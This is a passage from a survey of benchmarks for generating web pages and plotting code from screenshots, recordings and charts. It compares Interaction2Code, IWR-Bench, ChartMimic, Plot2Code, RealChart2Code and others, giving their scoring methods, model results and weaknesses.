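Both benchmarks start from an empty file, but developers spend much of their time changing existing pages. *DesignBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 900 items in plain HTML and the frameworks React, Vue and Angular. In 430 of the items, the model has to build a new page. Most of the editing items come from the histories of two online page builders, where a user had asked for a change and the tool had made it. For the 111 repair items, five doctoral students looked for pages with visible faults, such as overlapping text or crowded buttons, and fixed them by hand.

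The models did worse in the frameworks than in plain HTML. They made syntax errors that stopped the code from compiling, and they often repeated code instead of defining a reusable component. In editing and repair, they had the most difficulty finding the right place in the code or identifying the fault. Models that received only the code did better than models that received only the image, as expected when the task is to change code. Adding the image to the code helped very little, which is more surprising because the faults in the repair items are visible.

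*FullFront* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a different kind of editing task, in which the model gets a rough draft of a page and a screenshot of a richer version, and has to revise the draft to match the screenshot. A model judge graded the results from 0 to 10. The draft helped weaker models most. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 6.2 with the draft and 4.5 when it built pages from a screenshot alone, while GPT-4.1 scored 9.0 with the draft and 8.9 without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse with the draft, scoring 8.4 compared with 8.9 without it.

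FullFront also compares the generated code with reference code, and this score seems to favour the model that wrote the reference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the final reference pages, and it beat GPT-5 by 0.64 to 0.56 at building pages from screenshots. When Sun and colleagues had Grok 4 build a second set of pages, the order reversed and GPT-5 led by 0.60 to 0.51, although they take the second set as confirmation that their rankings are robust. FullFront does not test frameworks or responsiveness, so its high grades do not contradict the low code scores in TaoD2C-Bench.

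### A faithful page that breaks on another screen

Gui and colleagues print part of the code that Grok 4 generated for a phone page. The bar at the top is a plain "div" with absolute positioning, 20 pixels from the left, 56 from the top, 335 wide and 44 high. On a screen 375 pixels wide, a common size for phone designs, the bar has 20-pixel margins on both sides, and a screenshot at that width shows no problem.

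On a phone 430 pixels wide, the bar still ends at pixel 355, leaving 20 pixels free on the left and 75 on the right. On a screen 320 pixels wide, its last 35 pixels are off the edge, along with any button placed there. If someone enlarges the text, the bar stays 44 pixels high, and the words can spill over whatever is below. A full-width row with 20 pixels of padding would look the same in the benchmark's screenshot and would also fit the other two screens.

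## IWR-Bench and Interaction2Code: pages that must respond to the user

A click on a page may open a menu, put a product in a cart or load another page, but a screenshot shows the page in only one state. Xiao, Wan and colleagues (2024) counted the elements on ten real pages for *Interaction2Code* and found that more than half were interactive.

Interaction2Code supplies the missing states by adding a screenshot of the page after each interaction, while IWR-Bench provides a recording of someone using the page. Both use interaction tests, in which a program operates the generated page and checks what happens.

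### A screenshot before and a screenshot after

Xiao, Wan and colleagues took 100 pages from C4, the collection behind Design2Code. They added 27 from popular GitHub projects, because most C4 pages are traditional sites built without frameworks such as React. Four doctoral students tried out the pages and took screenshots before and after each interaction, ignoring trivial ones such as an underline that appears on hover. They kept between one and ten interactions per page, 374 in all. Most involve a button. The interactions most often change text or add a component, such as a pop-up, but some change a colour, move something or open a new page.

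The model receives the original screenshot and the later ones, and writes a single file of HTML, CSS and JavaScript. It must give the element behind the first interaction the id "interact1", and number the others in the same way. Selenium, a tool that controls a browser, finds each element by its id, operates it and takes a new screenshot. The scoring program compares the screenshots from before and after to find the region that changed, then compares that region with the one that changed on the real page. It uses CLIP to score overall similarity, and also scores structure, text and position. The implement rate is the share of interactions that Selenium can detect. This measure is lenient, because a button that does the wrong thing can still count.

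Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both from 2024, did best, with implement rates of 79% and 78% when given a plain prompt. Claude's text similarity was 0.60 for whole pages but only 0.38 for the changed regions. Part of this difference would be explained by interactions that fail completely, which seem to score zero. However, *Rendering-in-the-Loop* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) still found a gap when it tested the small open model Qwen3.5-9B and averaged only over interactions that the test could trigger. Text similarity was 0.77 for whole pages and 0.43 for the changed regions. A changed region often contains only a few words, so one wrong word lowers the score more there. Qwen3.5-9B's implement rate was 85%, higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but it had to build only one interaction at a time.

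Small changes are harder to reproduce. Gemini 1.5 Flash had its lowest structure and position scores on interactions that altered less than 2.5% of the page. Xiao, Wan and colleagues took ten pages with failed interactions and cropped the screenshots to make the change fill more of the picture. At three times the original magnification, CLIP similarity for the changed region rose from zero to almost 0.8. Because they had selected pages that failed, almost any change to the input might have brought some improvement.

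### Ten ways an interaction can fail

Four annotators with front-end experience examined a quarter of the interactions and sorted the faults into ten types. The examples come from the paper.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing element | The page has no chat button, so the chat window cannot open |
| No interaction | A click on size "M" leaves the displayed size unchanged |
| Wrong element | The fields for company donations appear after a click on a different option |
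| Wrong type of element | A progress bar replaces the input field for the price |
| Element in the wrong position | A button sits below the image instead of at the upper right |
| Effect in the wrong position | A pop-up opens in the centre instead of at the lower left |
| Wrong type of effect | Plain text appears instead of options to choose from |
| Effect on the wrong element | The "dark" button blackens one block but not the background |
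| Partial implementation | A button switches on but not off again |
| Wrong function | A date display opens instead of a date picker |

The most frequent failures were no interaction, partial implementation, missing elements and wrong functions. Annotators considered fewer than 10% of interactions usable when an element was missing, did nothing or had the wrong function. Partial implementation is partly a specification problem, because a before-and-after pair can show a button switching on but can't show that a second click should switch it off. A test that clicks only once won't detect this fault.

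Interaction2Code also leaves out anything that needs a server, such as logging in or a real search. Each of its interactions is a single step from the original page, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a page retains the effects of the user's earlier actions.

### IWR-Bench: from a recording to a score

*IWR-Bench* (2025), by Chen, Liu and colleagues, contains 113 tasks that trained annotators recorded on 100 real websites. The recordings average 35 seconds and about nine actions, and later actions often depend on earlier ones. The model receives the recording along with the page's images, icons and videos. These files have neutral names, such as asset_001.png, so the model has to match them to the recording by appearance.

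Models that do not accept video receive one frame per second, up to a limit of 64 frames. For the longest recording, which lasts almost three minutes, this leaves one frame every 2.7 seconds, so a click and its immediate effect can fall between two frames. *Video2Code* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of models that sample videos sparsely. The paper's model first looks through the whole recording, then requests short clips of the moments when the user acts.

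In one IWR-Bench task, the recording shows a shopper filtering an online shop's products by brand, sorting them by price and adding one to the cart. The benchmark also contains a list of these actions, hidden from the model. Each entry gives the type of action and describes the element in words instead of screen coordinates, so the test still works if the generated page has a slightly different layout. Some entries include a statement that must be true after the action (an assertion), and some call for a visual comparison.

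A testing agent opens the generated page and attempts the listed actions in order. An action fails if the agent cannot carry it out, for example because the element is missing, or if its assertion is false. Gemini 2.5 Pro checks the assertion against screenshots taken before and after the action. If the action succeeds and requires a visual comparison, the program compares the new screenshot with the reference image. Half of the visual score comes from measures of text and image similarity, and the other half is a grade from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

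Claude Sonnet 4 built a shop page on which filtering and sorting worked but adding to the cart did not. Suppose the test had only these three actions and the two successful ones received visual scores of 70 and 60. The functional score, the share of actions that succeeded, would be 66.7%. The visual score would be the average, 65, and the final score would be 0.7 × 66.7 + 0.3 × 65 = 66.2. The failed cart action would not lower the visual score, because the test never reached that state. On GPT-5's page for the same task, the product list did not appear at the start.

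### The gap between looks and function

Chen, Liu and colleagues tested 28 models in 2025 and concluded that the bottleneck is the logic of the interactions, not visual understanding. All 28 models had higher visual scores than functional scores. GPT-5 came first, with a visual score of 64.25 and a functional score of 24.39.

However, the two scores are not directly comparable. The functional score covers all actions, while the visual score covers only the states that the test reached, and the 64% measures similarity while the 24% is a success rate. The results by task type are better evidence that interaction was difficult. GPT-5's final score was 61.9 on pages that the user only scrolls through, 35.4 on simple changes such as filtering, 35.1 on longer workflows and 25.3 on games and other tasks with their own rules. One of the games was 2048, where the model has to infer from the recording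 how tiles move and merge. Grok 4 did this successfully, but the tiles did not merge properly in Qwen2.5-VL-72B's version.

Functional scores had risen a lot by late 2026. In the table, the September 2026 results come from Guo, Chen and colleagues, and the October results come from *InterWebCoder* (Xiao, Dai and colleagues, 2026). Each model wrote its page in one attempt.

| Model | Published | Functional | Visual | Final |
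|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 24.4 | 64.3 | 36.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | September 2025 | 22.3 | 61.3 | 34.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | September 2026 | 50.1 | 68.9 | 55.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | September 2026 | 50.9 | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | September 2026 | 34.3 | 54.7 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | October 2026 | 20.6 | 34.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | October 2026 | 38.5 | 63.0 | 45.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | October 2026 | 44.8 | 65.0 | 50.9 |
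| GPT-5.6 Luna | October 2026 | 80.0 | 65.5 | 75.7 |

GPT-5.6 Luna reversed the gap, scoring 80.0 on functionality and about the same as GPT-5 on visuals. Visual scores may have stayed flat partly because a model whose interactions work is graded on more of the later states. Neither 2026 paper tested the flagship models of late 2026, and the newest Interaction2Code result is for the small Qwen3.5-9B, so these scores do not show what the best current models can do.

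Qwen3.5-9B's final score differs by almost 16 points between the two papers, so comparisons are only reliable within a paper. In both, the models worked from screenshots of the page's states instead of the raw recording, so they did not have to find the important moments themselves. This may explain some of the improvement since 2025.

Xiao, Dai and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 5 on Vision2Web, where it scored lower for looks (36.2) than for function (59.0), the reverse of its IWR-Bench result. Vision2Web's judge compares pages component by component, which may make its visual grades stricter.

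Other tests from 2026 still found that models reproduced a page's appearance better than its function. In a test by Xu, Yang and colleagues on 85 recordings of real websites, Kimi K2.6 scored 86.1 on visuals and 73.1 on function. *WebVR* (2026), which grades pages rebuilt from videos, reported a best overall score of 79.1, for Kimi K2.5, but no model scored much above 60 on interaction and motion.

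Models do better if they can run the page and repair it. Guo, Chen and colleagues replayed the recorded actions on each generated page, had Kimi K2.6 describe the faults, and let the model that wrote the page edit its code over three rounds. When Kimi K2.6 also wrote the page, its final score rose from 55.6 to 65.9. However, the repairs targeted failures on the same actions that the benchmark then scored, so part of the gain may not carry over to the rest of the page.

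Training on similar material also helps. *WebVibe* (2026) reported a score of 77.4 for its own 9B model on its benchmark, compared with 49.1 for the best outside model, but the test pages came from the same distribution as the training data.

### What the tests miss and what they get wrong

An interaction test checks only one path through a page. In the shop recording, the customer chooses one brand, so a page that shows the same list for every brand could pass. IWR-Bench even instructs models to imitate server behaviour with fixed data.

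The kinds of action tested also matter. IWR-Bench mainly tests clicking, typing, scrolling and pressing keys. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* (2026) covers 871 actions of five types. The recordings Xiao, Dai and colleagues collected from real sites also include dragging and hovering. Some actions are easy to get right, since almost any long page scrolls. This may be why even the weakest model in the 2025 study had a functional score of 10%.

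Test scripts that look for particular names in the code can fail pages that work. On Interaction2Code, a working button counts as missing if the model left out its id. An experiment by Xiao, Dai and colleagues, whose test scripts find elements by ids such as "follow-button-salesforce", shows how large this effect can be. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B's pages contained 7% of the required ids and passed fewer than 1% of the test steps, although their CLIP similarity was 79%. The low pass rate mostly reflects the missing ids and is weak evidence of whether the buttons worked.

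Writing scripts that fit the page is difficult as well. Xiao, Dai and colleagues had a model write a page and a test script for each of 249 tasks, and 210 of the pairs failed at first. Using a set of rules, they attributed 67 failures to the page and 44 to the script, but could not tell which was at fault in the other 99.

A testing agent that finds elements by description avoids the problem with ids but can make other mistakes. Three doctoral students watched IWR-Bench's agent test 100 generated pages and found errors on three, mostly because two buttons had the same name. Xiao, Dai and colleagues report a much lower success rate of 65.8% for a GPT-5.6 Luna agent that checked pages during training, and take this as a sign that such agents are unreliable. But the pages were generated by a model still in training, so some of the failures may have been correct verdicts on broken pages.

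On 60 sample pages, IWR-Bench's visual score correlated with human ratings at 0.57 and its final score at 0.65. Chen, Liu and colleagues chose the weights in both scores to maximise these correlations, so agreement is probably somewhat lower on new pages.

### Screen2Bench: checking the tests themselves

A test should also reject wrong results, and *Screen2Bench* (Maheshwari, Dhole and colleagues, 2026), published in December, directly measures whether tests do. Its system rebuilds working applications from screen recordings to create practice environments and tests for computer-use agents, which are AI systems that operate software through its interface. It is therefore a tool for building benchmarks, not a ranking of models. The researchers work with healthcare software, where access to the original applications is often restricted.

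The system extracts the text from each recorded screen. Builder agents recreate the screens, while separate critic agents compare the results with the recording. Other agents write tasks with automatic checks, then try correct and deliberately incorrect solutions. Maheshwari and colleagues compared this system with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, working alone from the same recordings of three applications.

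With Claude Opus 5.5 as the model, Claude Code alone rebuilt most of the screens. A program that clicked through its versions reached 23 of 30 reference screens, compared with 27 for Screen2Bench. The gap was much larger for the tests. A task counted as working if an agent could complete it and its checks accepted correct solutions and rejected simulated wrong ones. Only 6 of Claude Code's 46 tasks worked, compared with 37 of 40 for Screen2Bench. Screen2Bench makes similar checks while it builds, so it should do well on this measure, but Claude Code's low score still suggests that a strong model can rebuild an application without being able to test it properly.

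Maheshwari and colleagues also measured check strength, the share of entered values that would make a check fail if they were wrong. In the insurance authorisation application, the checks that Claude Code wrote covered 94 of 114 values, so an agent could have entered any of the other 20 incorrectly without losing credit. IWR-Bench's assertions could miss errors in a similar way. Chen, Liu and colleagues used a large model to verify the assertions against the original recordings, but an assertion that the cart contains one item, for example, could match the recording and still accept the wrong item.

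## ChartMimic: rewriting the plotting code behind a chart

A single image of a static chart shows everything its readers will see, but it shows the data only as lengths, positions and colours, and it leaves out the code that drew them. Someone who wants to redraw a published figure with new results needs that code. Cheng Yang, Chufan Shi and colleagues built *ChartMimic* to test whether multimodal models can write it from the image. They released a first version with 1,000 items in June 2024 and enlarged it for publication in 2025.

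### The charts and the two tasks

The enlarged benchmark has 4,800 human-curated items, each with a figure, an instruction and the Python code that draws the figure. The charts are of kinds found in scientific papers in physics, computer science, economics and other fields. They cover 18 regular types, such as bar charts, line charts and heatmaps, and four advanced types, which include charts that combine several types and charts with a smaller chart set inside them. The 22 types divide into 201 subcategories.

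In half of the items, the model has to reproduce the figure, a task called Direct Mimic. In the other half, called Customized Mimic, the instruction includes new data, which the model has to plot in the style of the figure. If the figure shows three methods as hatched bars with the legend above the plot, the new chart should have the same hatching, colours and legend position but different numbers. Customized Mimic is closer to what researchers do with a figure they like. The model also has to read less from the figure, because it gets the values as text.

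### Tracing what the program draws

The first score is the execution rate, the share of generated programs that run and produce a picture. The others compare the generated chart with the reference at two levels.

For the low-level score, the scoring program runs both the generated and the reference code and records what each one draws, a method called tracing. One program may write five labels with five lines of code while another uses a loop, but both traces contain the same five labels. Tracing therefore avoids the main weakness of comparing code as text. It also doesn't require recognising small print in the rendered image, which Si and colleagues found too unreliable for webpages.

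The scoring program extracts four things from the traces: the text in the chart, the layout of its panels, the chart types and the colours. It computes an F1 score for each, as TaoD2C-Bench does for its requirements. Suppose the reference chart has 10 labels and the generated chart has 9, of which 8 match. Precision is 8/9 and recall is 8/10, so F1 is

2 × 8 / (9 + 10) = 16/19, or about 0.84.

A model can't raise this score by adding labels at random, because each wrong label increases the denominator. Colours, unlike labels, earn partial credit when they are close to the original, since two shades of blue can look almost the same. The low-level score is the average of the four F1 scores, expressed out of 100.

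The high-level score comes from a model judge, originally GPT-4o, which compares the two pictures and scores the generated one out of 100. Its instructions divide the points among chart types (20), layout (10), text (20), data (20), style (20) and clarity (10). The overall score is the average of the low-level and high-level scores.

### A chart with the wrong bar heights

Suppose a bar chart has bars of 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 on an axis from 0 to 100, and a model draws them at 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 but gets everything else right. The title, labels, single panel, chart type and colours all match, so all four F1 scores are 1 and the low-level score is 100, even though the last bar is a quarter too short.

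The judge could deduct points for the data, but data are worth only 20 points, and it is instructed to check trends and the number of data groups. Both charts have five bars that rise in even steps, so they match on both. Even if the judge deducted all 20 points, the chart would have an overall score of 90. The low-level score would fall only if the chart printed the heights above the bars. If it also had ten other labels, 12 of the 15 pieces of text would still match, because both charts include a 20 and a 50 among the heights. The text score would fall to 0.80 and the low-level score to 95.

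The bar heights matter most to anyone who wants to use the chart. *ChartAnchor* (2025) argues that the usual metrics in chart benchmarks don't measure whether the underlying data are correct. Its scoring program extracts the data from the figure that the generated code creates, using a separate extractor for each chart type. For a line chart, it extracts each point's series name, x value and y value. For a candlestick chart of share prices, it extracts each candlestick's opening, closing, highest and lowest prices. Bars with the wrong heights would therefore count as errors. *RealChart2Code* (2026), a harder benchmark built from real data, compares how the two programs handle data.

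Another way to check the numbers is to ask questions about the generated chart. *CharTide* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train models. GPT-5 wrote ten questions about each original chart, covering features such as titles, legends and numerical trends. A second model answered them from the generated chart, and the share of correct answers, with a tolerance for numerical ones, became part of the reward. Because the method depends on how well the second model reads charts, Zheng and colleagues kept only charts for which it had answered at least nine of the ten questions correctly from the original.

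### Scores in 2024 and 2026

In the results published with *ChartMimic*, GPT-4o averaged 82.2 across the two tasks and InternVL2-Llama3-76B, an open model, averaged 61.6. The table shows newer results for direct reproduction that Sun, Gong and colleagues published in October 2026. They tested the models on 1,800 charts and used GPT-5.5 as the judge because they had trouble getting access to the original judge.

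| Model | Execution rate | Text | Layout | Type | Colour | Low-level | Judge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.4 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 72.8 | 64.9 | 76.4 | 72.0 | 74.2 |
| PrismaCoder-9B | 95.5 | 88.8 | 92.8 | 74.9 | 69.9 | 81.6 | 73.8 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.8 | 81.7 | 82.8 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 78.0 | 81.7 | 79.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.1 | 90.2 | 92.0 | 73.1 | 69.1 | 81.1 | 79.7 | 80.4 |
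| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.1 | 91.9 | 94.2 | 68.5 | 66.4 | 80.2 | 80.7 | 80.5 |
| PrismaCoder-35B | 96.2 | 90.4 | 94.0 | 76.3 | 73.0 | 83.4 | 80.7 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6 | 90.5 | 92.5 | 78.7 | 78.9 | 85.1 | 83.0 | 84.1 |

GPT-4o scores only 74.2 here, and the change of judge explains most of the drop from its 2024 average. The best score in the table is only two points above that old average, but this understates the progress since then. Zheng and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and the open models VinciCoder-7B and VinciCoder-8B, using GPT-4o as the judge. For these three models, their low-level scores are within four points of those reported by Sun, Gong and colleagues, but their judge scores are 15 to 17 points higher. GPT-4o, for example, got 87.7 with itself as the judge and 72.0 with GPT-5.5. The change of judge makes a bigger difference than the gap between GPT-4o and the best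 model in the table. *ChartJudgeBench* (2026) is a separate benchmark for testing judges on this task.

The choice of judge also affects how close models come to the maximum score. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, which used GPT-4o as the judge, GPT-5 had a judge score of 94.7 and an execution rate of 96.8. If a program that fails to run gets zero, the charts GPT-5 did produce averaged about 98 out of 100, which leaves a better model little room to score higher on chart quality. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, every model loses at least 17 points. Neither paper tested the flagship models of late 2026, which may well score closer to the maximum.

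The low-level score leaves more room for improvement in principle, though some of that improvement may not be achievable. Most of the newer models score close to the maximum on text and layout. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.2 on layout, and 97.1% of its programs ran, so the 2.9% that failed could account for half of the 5.8 points it lost. Every model in the table scores lowest on type and colour.

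Tracing may be responsible for part of this weakness. A plotting library usually offers several ways to draw the same thing. For example, a shaded band can be drawn as a filled area between two curves or as a polygon, and the two may look identical but leave different traces. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored four points lower than GPT-4o on chart type, yet the judge rated its charts almost nine points higher overall. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored nearly ten points lower than Gemini 3 Flash on layout, but the judge's ratings of their charts differed by about one point. These gaps seem more likely to come from differences in how the models write code than from models confusing bars with lines or misplacing panels.

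The opposite error also occurs, when the code-level score is high but the picture is poor. *From Charts to Code* (2025), a harder chart benchmark, reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 94.4 for chart type when rules compared the code, but only 40.7 when a model judged the rendered charts. A trace can confirm that a program draws bars in the right colours even if the legend covers half of them. It is therefore sensible for ChartMimic to use both a trace and a judge, and the two scores are more informative separately than as an average.

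### Programs that fail, and models trained on charts

For weaker models, much of the difficulty is writing code that runs. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, reinforcement learning with their reward raised the execution rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, from 75.0% to 94.5%, and the judge's score from 51.8 to 76.7. If failed programs get zero, the average score of the charts that rendered rose from 69 to 81. The higher execution rate alone would have raised the judge's score to about 65, so roughly half of the gain came from programs that no longer crashed.

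Zheng and colleagues also tried training chart reading and programming separately. Increasing the number of chart-and-code pairs from 800,000 to a million raised the low-level score only from 77.5 to 77.6. Adding 500,000 charts with written descriptions, which train chart reading without any code, raised it to 78.8. A further 400,000 examples of turning descriptions into code, without images, mainly improved the execution rate, from 92.5% to 94.3%. The gains are small, but they suggest that weaknesses in both skills were still limiting the model.

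Execution rates for the same model can vary between papers. *Who Leads Now?* (August 2026) gives Qwen2.5-VL-72B a rate of 69.2%, compared with 75.3% in Zheng and colleagues' tests. The same table gives GLM-4.6V an execution rate of 48.3% and a low-level score of 73.0. If failed programs counted as zero, the score could be at most 48.3, so either the average leaves them out or one of these figures is wrong.

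Training on charts can also raise a small model's scores above those of much stronger models. Before its extra training, the model behind PrismaCoder-9B had a low-level score of 58.4 and a judge score of 55.6, the lowest in the comparison by Sun, Gong and colleagues. Afterwards it beat GPT-4o on both. PrismaCoder-35B has a higher overall score than Claude Opus 4.6. *ViCo* (September 2026) reports 81.5 on direct reproduction for its own 8B model and 69.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the customised task, all of the 8B model's programs ran.

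These specialists are not better at plotting in general. Sun, Gong and colleagues also ran PandasPlotBench, which asks for charts from written descriptions. 9.3% of PrismaCoder-35B's programs were incorrect and its visual score was 62.4, compared with 1.7% and 76.0 for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers point out that PandasPlotBench relies heavily on examples from matplotlib's gallery, while their training data lean towards more varied and realistic work. That may partly explain the gap, but the ChartMimic ranking would still mislead a company choosing a model to make its charts.

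### Plot2Code

A month before ChartMimic, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2024) introduced *Plot2Code*, a much smaller benchmark for the same kind of task. They collected 841 blocks of code from matplotlib's online gallery, which shows each example plot beside the program that draws it. They kept the blocks that were complete and produced a plot, removed animated and interactive plots, and chose the final set by hand. This left 132 plots containing 293 panels. With so few plots, each failed program lowers the execution rate by 0.76 percentage points.

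Plot2Code reports the execution rate, which Wu and colleagues call the code pass rate, and two other scores. The text-match ratio measures whether the generated plot contains the same text as the original, with nothing missing or added. A judge, GPT-4V in the original study, rates overall similarity from 1 to 10. Plot2Code does not trace chart types or colours. Wrong bar heights would again leave the text-match ratio unchanged unless the numbers are printed in the plot.

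Wu and colleagues tested whether these scores can distinguish good plots from bad ones. They compared close reproductions by GPT-4V with poor ones by Mini-Gemini-2B, a small open model. Pixel error and SSIM, a standard measure of structural similarity between images, showed no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.22 and 0.21), probably because most plots share a white background and a similar frame. CLIP similarity, text match and the judge separated the groups clearly, with the judge performing best. However, this test was easy and possibly biased, because the judge was GPT-4V and was rating its own plots against those of a much weaker model. The judge's ratings correlated only moderately (0.48) with 920 human evaluations.

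Plot2Code includes a written description of each plot. GPT-4 wrote these from the original code, with instructions to include the data but no programming details. A model can try to reproduce a plot from the picture, the description or both. The results for GPT-4 and its multimodal version, GPT-4V, are from 2024.

| Model | Input | Execution rate | Text match | Judge (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
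| GPT-4V | Picture | 84.1 | 57.7 | 6.48 |
| GPT-4 | Description | 80.3 | 68.0 | 7.36 |
| GPT-4V | Picture and description | 81.8 | 70.7 | 7.68 |

GPT-4 did better with only a description of the plot than GPT-4V did with only the picture, and adding the picture to the description helped only a little. These results suggest that reading the picture was hard, but part of the gap comes from information in the description that nobody could read from the picture. Many gallery plots show random numbers, and GPT-4 had instructions to pass on the random seed, the starting value that makes a program produce the same "random" numbers again. With the seed, a model can redraw a cloud of points exactly, without having to measure every point from the picture.

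The description also made programs more likely to fail. Gemini Pro's execution rate fell from 68.2% to 55.3%, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the extra requirements made the code harder to write. The original scores exclude these failures because they cover only the plots that rendered. With the description, Gemini Pro scored 7.10 and the text-only ChatGPT scored 6.59. If failures count as zero, ChatGPT leads by 5.3 to 3.9.

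Zheng and colleagues therefore averaged over all 132 plots and replaced the judge with GPT-4o. Given only the picture, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 7.45, GPT-5 7.28 and GPT-4o 5.66. More than a tenth of each model's programs still failed. *ViCo* reports much higher ratings, 8.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash is unlikely to be more than a point better than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the two papers probably scored the plots differently.

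Plot2Code is more exposed to contamination than most benchmarks. Its plots and their code come from the public documentation of a very popular library, so a model may reproduce code it saw in training. The benchmark is still a useful check on models trained for ChartMimic-style charts. On ChartMimic, the judge gave MSRL-7B, an open chart model, 87.4 and GPT-4o 87.7, but on Plot2Code MSRL-7B was rated 3.24 and GPT-4o 5.66. MSRL-7B's final training stage, reinforcement learning, raised its execution rate on ChartMimic from 92.6% to 94.3% but lowered it on Plot2Code from 77.3% to 62.9%.

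## RealChart2Code, Chart2Code and IChart2Code: real data, many panels and interactive charts

By late 2025 the best models had little room to improve on ChartMimic. *RealChart2Code* reports a comparison run on that benchmark in which Gemini 3 Pro scored 96.0 on direct reproduction and 96.8 on the customised task. These are probably the judge's scores alone, since tracing the code gives lower ones.

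Newer benchmarks make the task harder. RealChart2Code (March 2026) uses large real datasets and figures with many panels. Chart2Code, first released in 2025 and since revised, adds editing and long tables. IChart2Code (September 2026) requires charts that respond to the user.

### RealChart2Code: real datasets and many panels

RealChart2Code contains 1,016 figures, each with several panels or several chart types combined. The figures are based on 1,036 datasets with about 860 million rows in total, selected from more than 8,000 on Kaggle, a site where people share data. Five Python programmers wrote the reference code by hand, so models can't have seen it in a public gallery, as they may have seen Plot2Code's.

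Each figure appears in two tasks. In replication, the model gets only the image and may invent data that look the same when plotted. In reproduction, it also gets the raw data files and has to work out which columns, filters and averages produced the figure. The third task, refinement, has 864 items. The developers put mistakes, such as a wrong column or overlapping labels, into correct code. The model then gets the flawed code, the resulting chart and a request for a fix, in a conversation of several turns.

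A program that fails to run scores zero. A panel of model judges grades the charts from the other programs 0, 1 or 2 on eight criteria (chart type, layout, text, axes, colours, style, completeness and data), for a maximum of 16. In the reproduction task, the data grade depends on whether the program processes the data as the reference code does. The judges agreed well with human experts on 600 outputs from Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Cohen's kappa of 0.83). As on ChartMimic, data have little effect on the score, since a chart whose only fault was wrong bar heights would lose 2 of the 16 points.

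The table shows six of the 14 models, with the share of programs that ran in brackets.

| Model | Replication | Reproduction | Refinement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.8 (88%) | 7.4 (86%) | 9.4 (91%) | 8.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.0 (82%) | 6.7 (69%) | 8.5 (84%) | 8.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.1 (86%) | 5.7 (74%) | 8.0 (89%) | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.7 (71%) | 4.8 (65%) | 5.8 (73%) | 5.4 |
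| Qwen3-VL-235B | 3.3 (49%) | 2.4 (38%) | 5.1 (65%) | 3.6 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 3.5 (54%) | 2.5 (49%) | 4.3 (60%) | 3.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro averages about half the maximum score, compared with 96% on ChartMimic, and Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 80% to 23%. Part of the drop comes from the grading scale. A slightly misplaced legend or a colour that is a little too dark reduces a grade from 2 to 1, so a chart with one small flaw on every criterion scores 8 out of 16. A judge marking the whole chart out of 100 would probably give it more than 50. Crashes also lower the average. In replication, 18% of Gemini 3 Pro's programs failed, compared with under 3% on ChartMimic's direct task, and the charts it did produce averaged 11 out of 16.

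Most surprisingly, all five proprietary models scored lower when they were given the data (reproduction) than when they had to estimate the values (replication). About two thirds of Gemini 3 Pro's loss came from additional crashes. Claude Opus 4.5 crashed about as often with the data as without it and lost only 0.4 points.

Open models often called libraries or functions that don't exist, and when their code ran, panels overlapped or the grid was wrong. The proprietary models mostly got the structure right but plotted a series on the wrong axis or gave it the wrong visual attributes. *RealChart2Code* also reports that they made very few syntax errors. But 12% to 37% of their replication programs failed, which is hard to reconcile with that claim unless many of the failures had another cause, such as the two-minute time limit.

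In refinement, models often fixed the requested fault but broke something that had been correct. The scores also suggest this. If the original mistake had completely spoiled two of the eight criteria, a model that returned the code unchanged would have scored 12, but no model averaged more than 9.4.

### Chart2Code: reproduction, editing and long tables

*From Charts to Code* introduces the Chart2Code benchmark. The revised paper lists 2,186 tasks, while the project page of CSU-JPG, the group at Central South University in China that leads the project, lists 2,023. Scores also differ; for direct reproduction, Claude Sonnet 4's charts scored 32.4 out of 100 in the revised paper and 25.5 on the project page.

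Level 1 has 863 reproduction tasks, some of which supply new data to plot in the style of the reference image. Level 2 has 1,010 editing tasks, in which the model sees a chart and has to write code for a changed version, for example with a trend line, a correlation calculated from the data, or a separate panel for each category. Level 3 has 313 tasks, in which the model has to turn a long, unprocessed table into a chart. The spreadsheets average 2,647 lines, and the longest has more than 30,000.

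The table gives the share of programs that ran and GPT-5-mini's grade out of 100 for the rendered charts. The grades appear to exclude programs that failed.

| Model | Level 1, direct: ran | Grade | Level 2: ran | Grade | Level 3: ran | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.5% | 45.4 | 97.2% | 33.4 | 30.0% | 36.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 43.7 | 96.0% | 33.0 | 20.1% | 16.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.5% | 32.4 | 90.2% | 25.4 | 46.7% | 16.6 |
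| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 63.8% | 21.0 | 74.6% | 16.7 | no result | no result |

If failures count as zero, Gemini 3 Pro's grade falls from 44 on Level 1 to 32 on Level 2 and 11 on Level 3. *From Charts to Code* attributes most of the Level 3 failures to tables that exceeded the models' input limits, so the drop on that level is weak evidence about plotting ability. A programmer given a 30,000-line table would read only the column names and a few rows, then let the program load the file.

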